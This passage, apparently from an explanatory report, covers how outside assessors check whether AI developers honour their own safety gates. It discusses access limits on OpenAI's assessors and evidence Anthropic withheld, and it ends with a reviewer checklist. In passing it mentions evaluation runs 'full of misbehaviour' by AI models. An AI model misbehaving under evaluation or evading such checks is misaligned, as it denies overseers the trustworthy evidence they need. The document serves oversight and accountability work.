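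Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports further restrictions. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee who knows that a manager moved a threshold, or restarted a run without approval, would therefore find it hard to tell an assessor in confidence.

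OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly over how they shared information during an outside collaboration, saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditors need an employee's access to achieve their purpose, and that hiring them for one specific job is not enough.

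None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap, which thezvi identifies, is the most serious one for anyone trying to verify a hold. METR could find that a run was full of misbehaviour without learning whether the run should have started. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, which would come much closer to checking a gate because it would cover how test results affect release decisions.

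Anthropic says it gives its outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. But when METR reported that the company's progress had nearly doubled in speed, Anthropic had kept much of the evidence out of public view for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI, which cites TechCrunch. Readers of such a report have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's alone.

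A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents. California has sued OpenAI, but the state's claims are unproven allegations, so they are not evidence that OpenAI broke a promise. Court cases are slow, and it may take years after a training run for one to reveal that the developer skipped a safety check.

### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer should ask for records made at the time, because a company can easily write a convincing explanation afterwards. Before testing begins, the developer can give the reviewer a digital fingerprint of the document that defines the gate, so that it can later show that nobody has changed a threshold. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the text but changes if anyone alters even one word. When the evaluation ends, the developer shows the reviewer the document, and the reviewer computes the code again to check that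 it matches.

For training runs, the reviewer should compare the developer's logs with those of the company that supplies the chips or the data centre. The supplier may not know what each job was for, but it can often confirm how many chips were busy and when. If the two sets of logs differ, the reviewer knows which weeks to examine.

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the developer fix a launch date before it had the results? | Dated messages to customers, and the evaluation's completion report |
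| Did testers get the time and access they had planned for? | The original test plan, access logs and a statement from the testers |
| Did anyone change a threshold after seeing the result? | The fingerprinted gate document and the date of every revision |
| Did past spending influence the decision? | The decision memo, with a list of the costs the developer could still avoid |
| Did follow-on work continue during the hold? | Chip logs from developer and supplier, and the ancestry of each checkpoint |
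| Did the developer weaken a safeguard because of a rival? | Its evidence about the rival's system, and its public notice of the change |
| Did anyone object, and what happened then? | Written objections and replies, and confidential interviews with staff the reviewer chose |
| What ended the hold? | The conditions set at the start, and a repeat of the failed test by an outsider |

If the developer considers a record too sensitive to hand over, the reviewer can read it on site and publish only whether it supports the developer's account. If the developer refuses that too, the reviewer should publish the question and say that the developer would not answer it.
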